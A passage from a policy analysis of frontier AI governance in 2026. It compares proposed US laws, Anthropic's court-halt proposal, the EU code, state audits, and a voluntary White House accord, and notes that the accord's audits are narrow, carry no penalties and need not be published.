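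- Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this instead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Anthropic's proposal would let a court order some of the halts that the company had promised to impose on itself. A court could act only if a model posed an imminent risk, from certain causes, of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That is a high bar, but someone outside the company could apply these numbers, which is true of few of the thresholds in companies' frameworks.

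The absence of external verification in almost every study supports this view, as does Anthropic's own reasoning. If a company can't stop because its rivals won't, the obvious solution is a rule that binds all of them. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote such rules than its argument implied it should. The US government has also shown that an order can stop a company. In June 2026 it used export controls, rather than any promise the company had made, to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, longer than OpenAI's pause in September.

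However, legal rules can leave the public with less information. CSET pointed out that the EU code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. A regulator may therefore learn much more while researchers such as those at SaferAI have less to read. The code also lets each company choose how much risk is acceptable, the same discretion that weakened the Seoul thresholds.

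Governments may not be ready to do the checking either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had relatively good institutions on paper but were weaker at technical evaluation, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable. The report calls for coordinated verification so that people can check safety commitments, compare them and track whether companies carry them out.

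SB 53 had been in force for less than a year by late 2026, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows whether auditors will get enough access or whether companies will write cautious frameworks to avoid fines. Federal law could also change these requirements before then, since Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November 2026 elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that both parties were interested in frontier AI safety but predicted that divided government would make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

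### The White House accord

The US government continued to use voluntary promises. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asked developers to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web reported. The administration then decided not to publish the framework for these reviews. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). The Seoul commitments, by contrast, were public, so outsiders could compare a company's framework with them.

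On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, have also signed the Seoul commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would "police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

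In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

The accord goes further than Seoul on auditors because it commits each company to working with one, while Seoul's Commitment VIII asked companies only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The board committee is also an improvement for most of the six companies, since SaferAI had found that only OpenAI had a clearly described board committee overseeing AI risk.

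But the auditor's task is narrow. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as designed even if the company designed it badly or released a model too dangerous for any monitoring to make safe. The four layers contain no risk thresholds or promise to halt.

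Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring warned that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, which is an obstacle to the coordination Anthropic says it needs.

The companies also face no penalties and don't have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The signatories left open whether to turn the steps into law later. When an auditor tells a company's board that its controls have failed, the public may not find out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the day after the signing that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, though no auditor could have reported under it by then.
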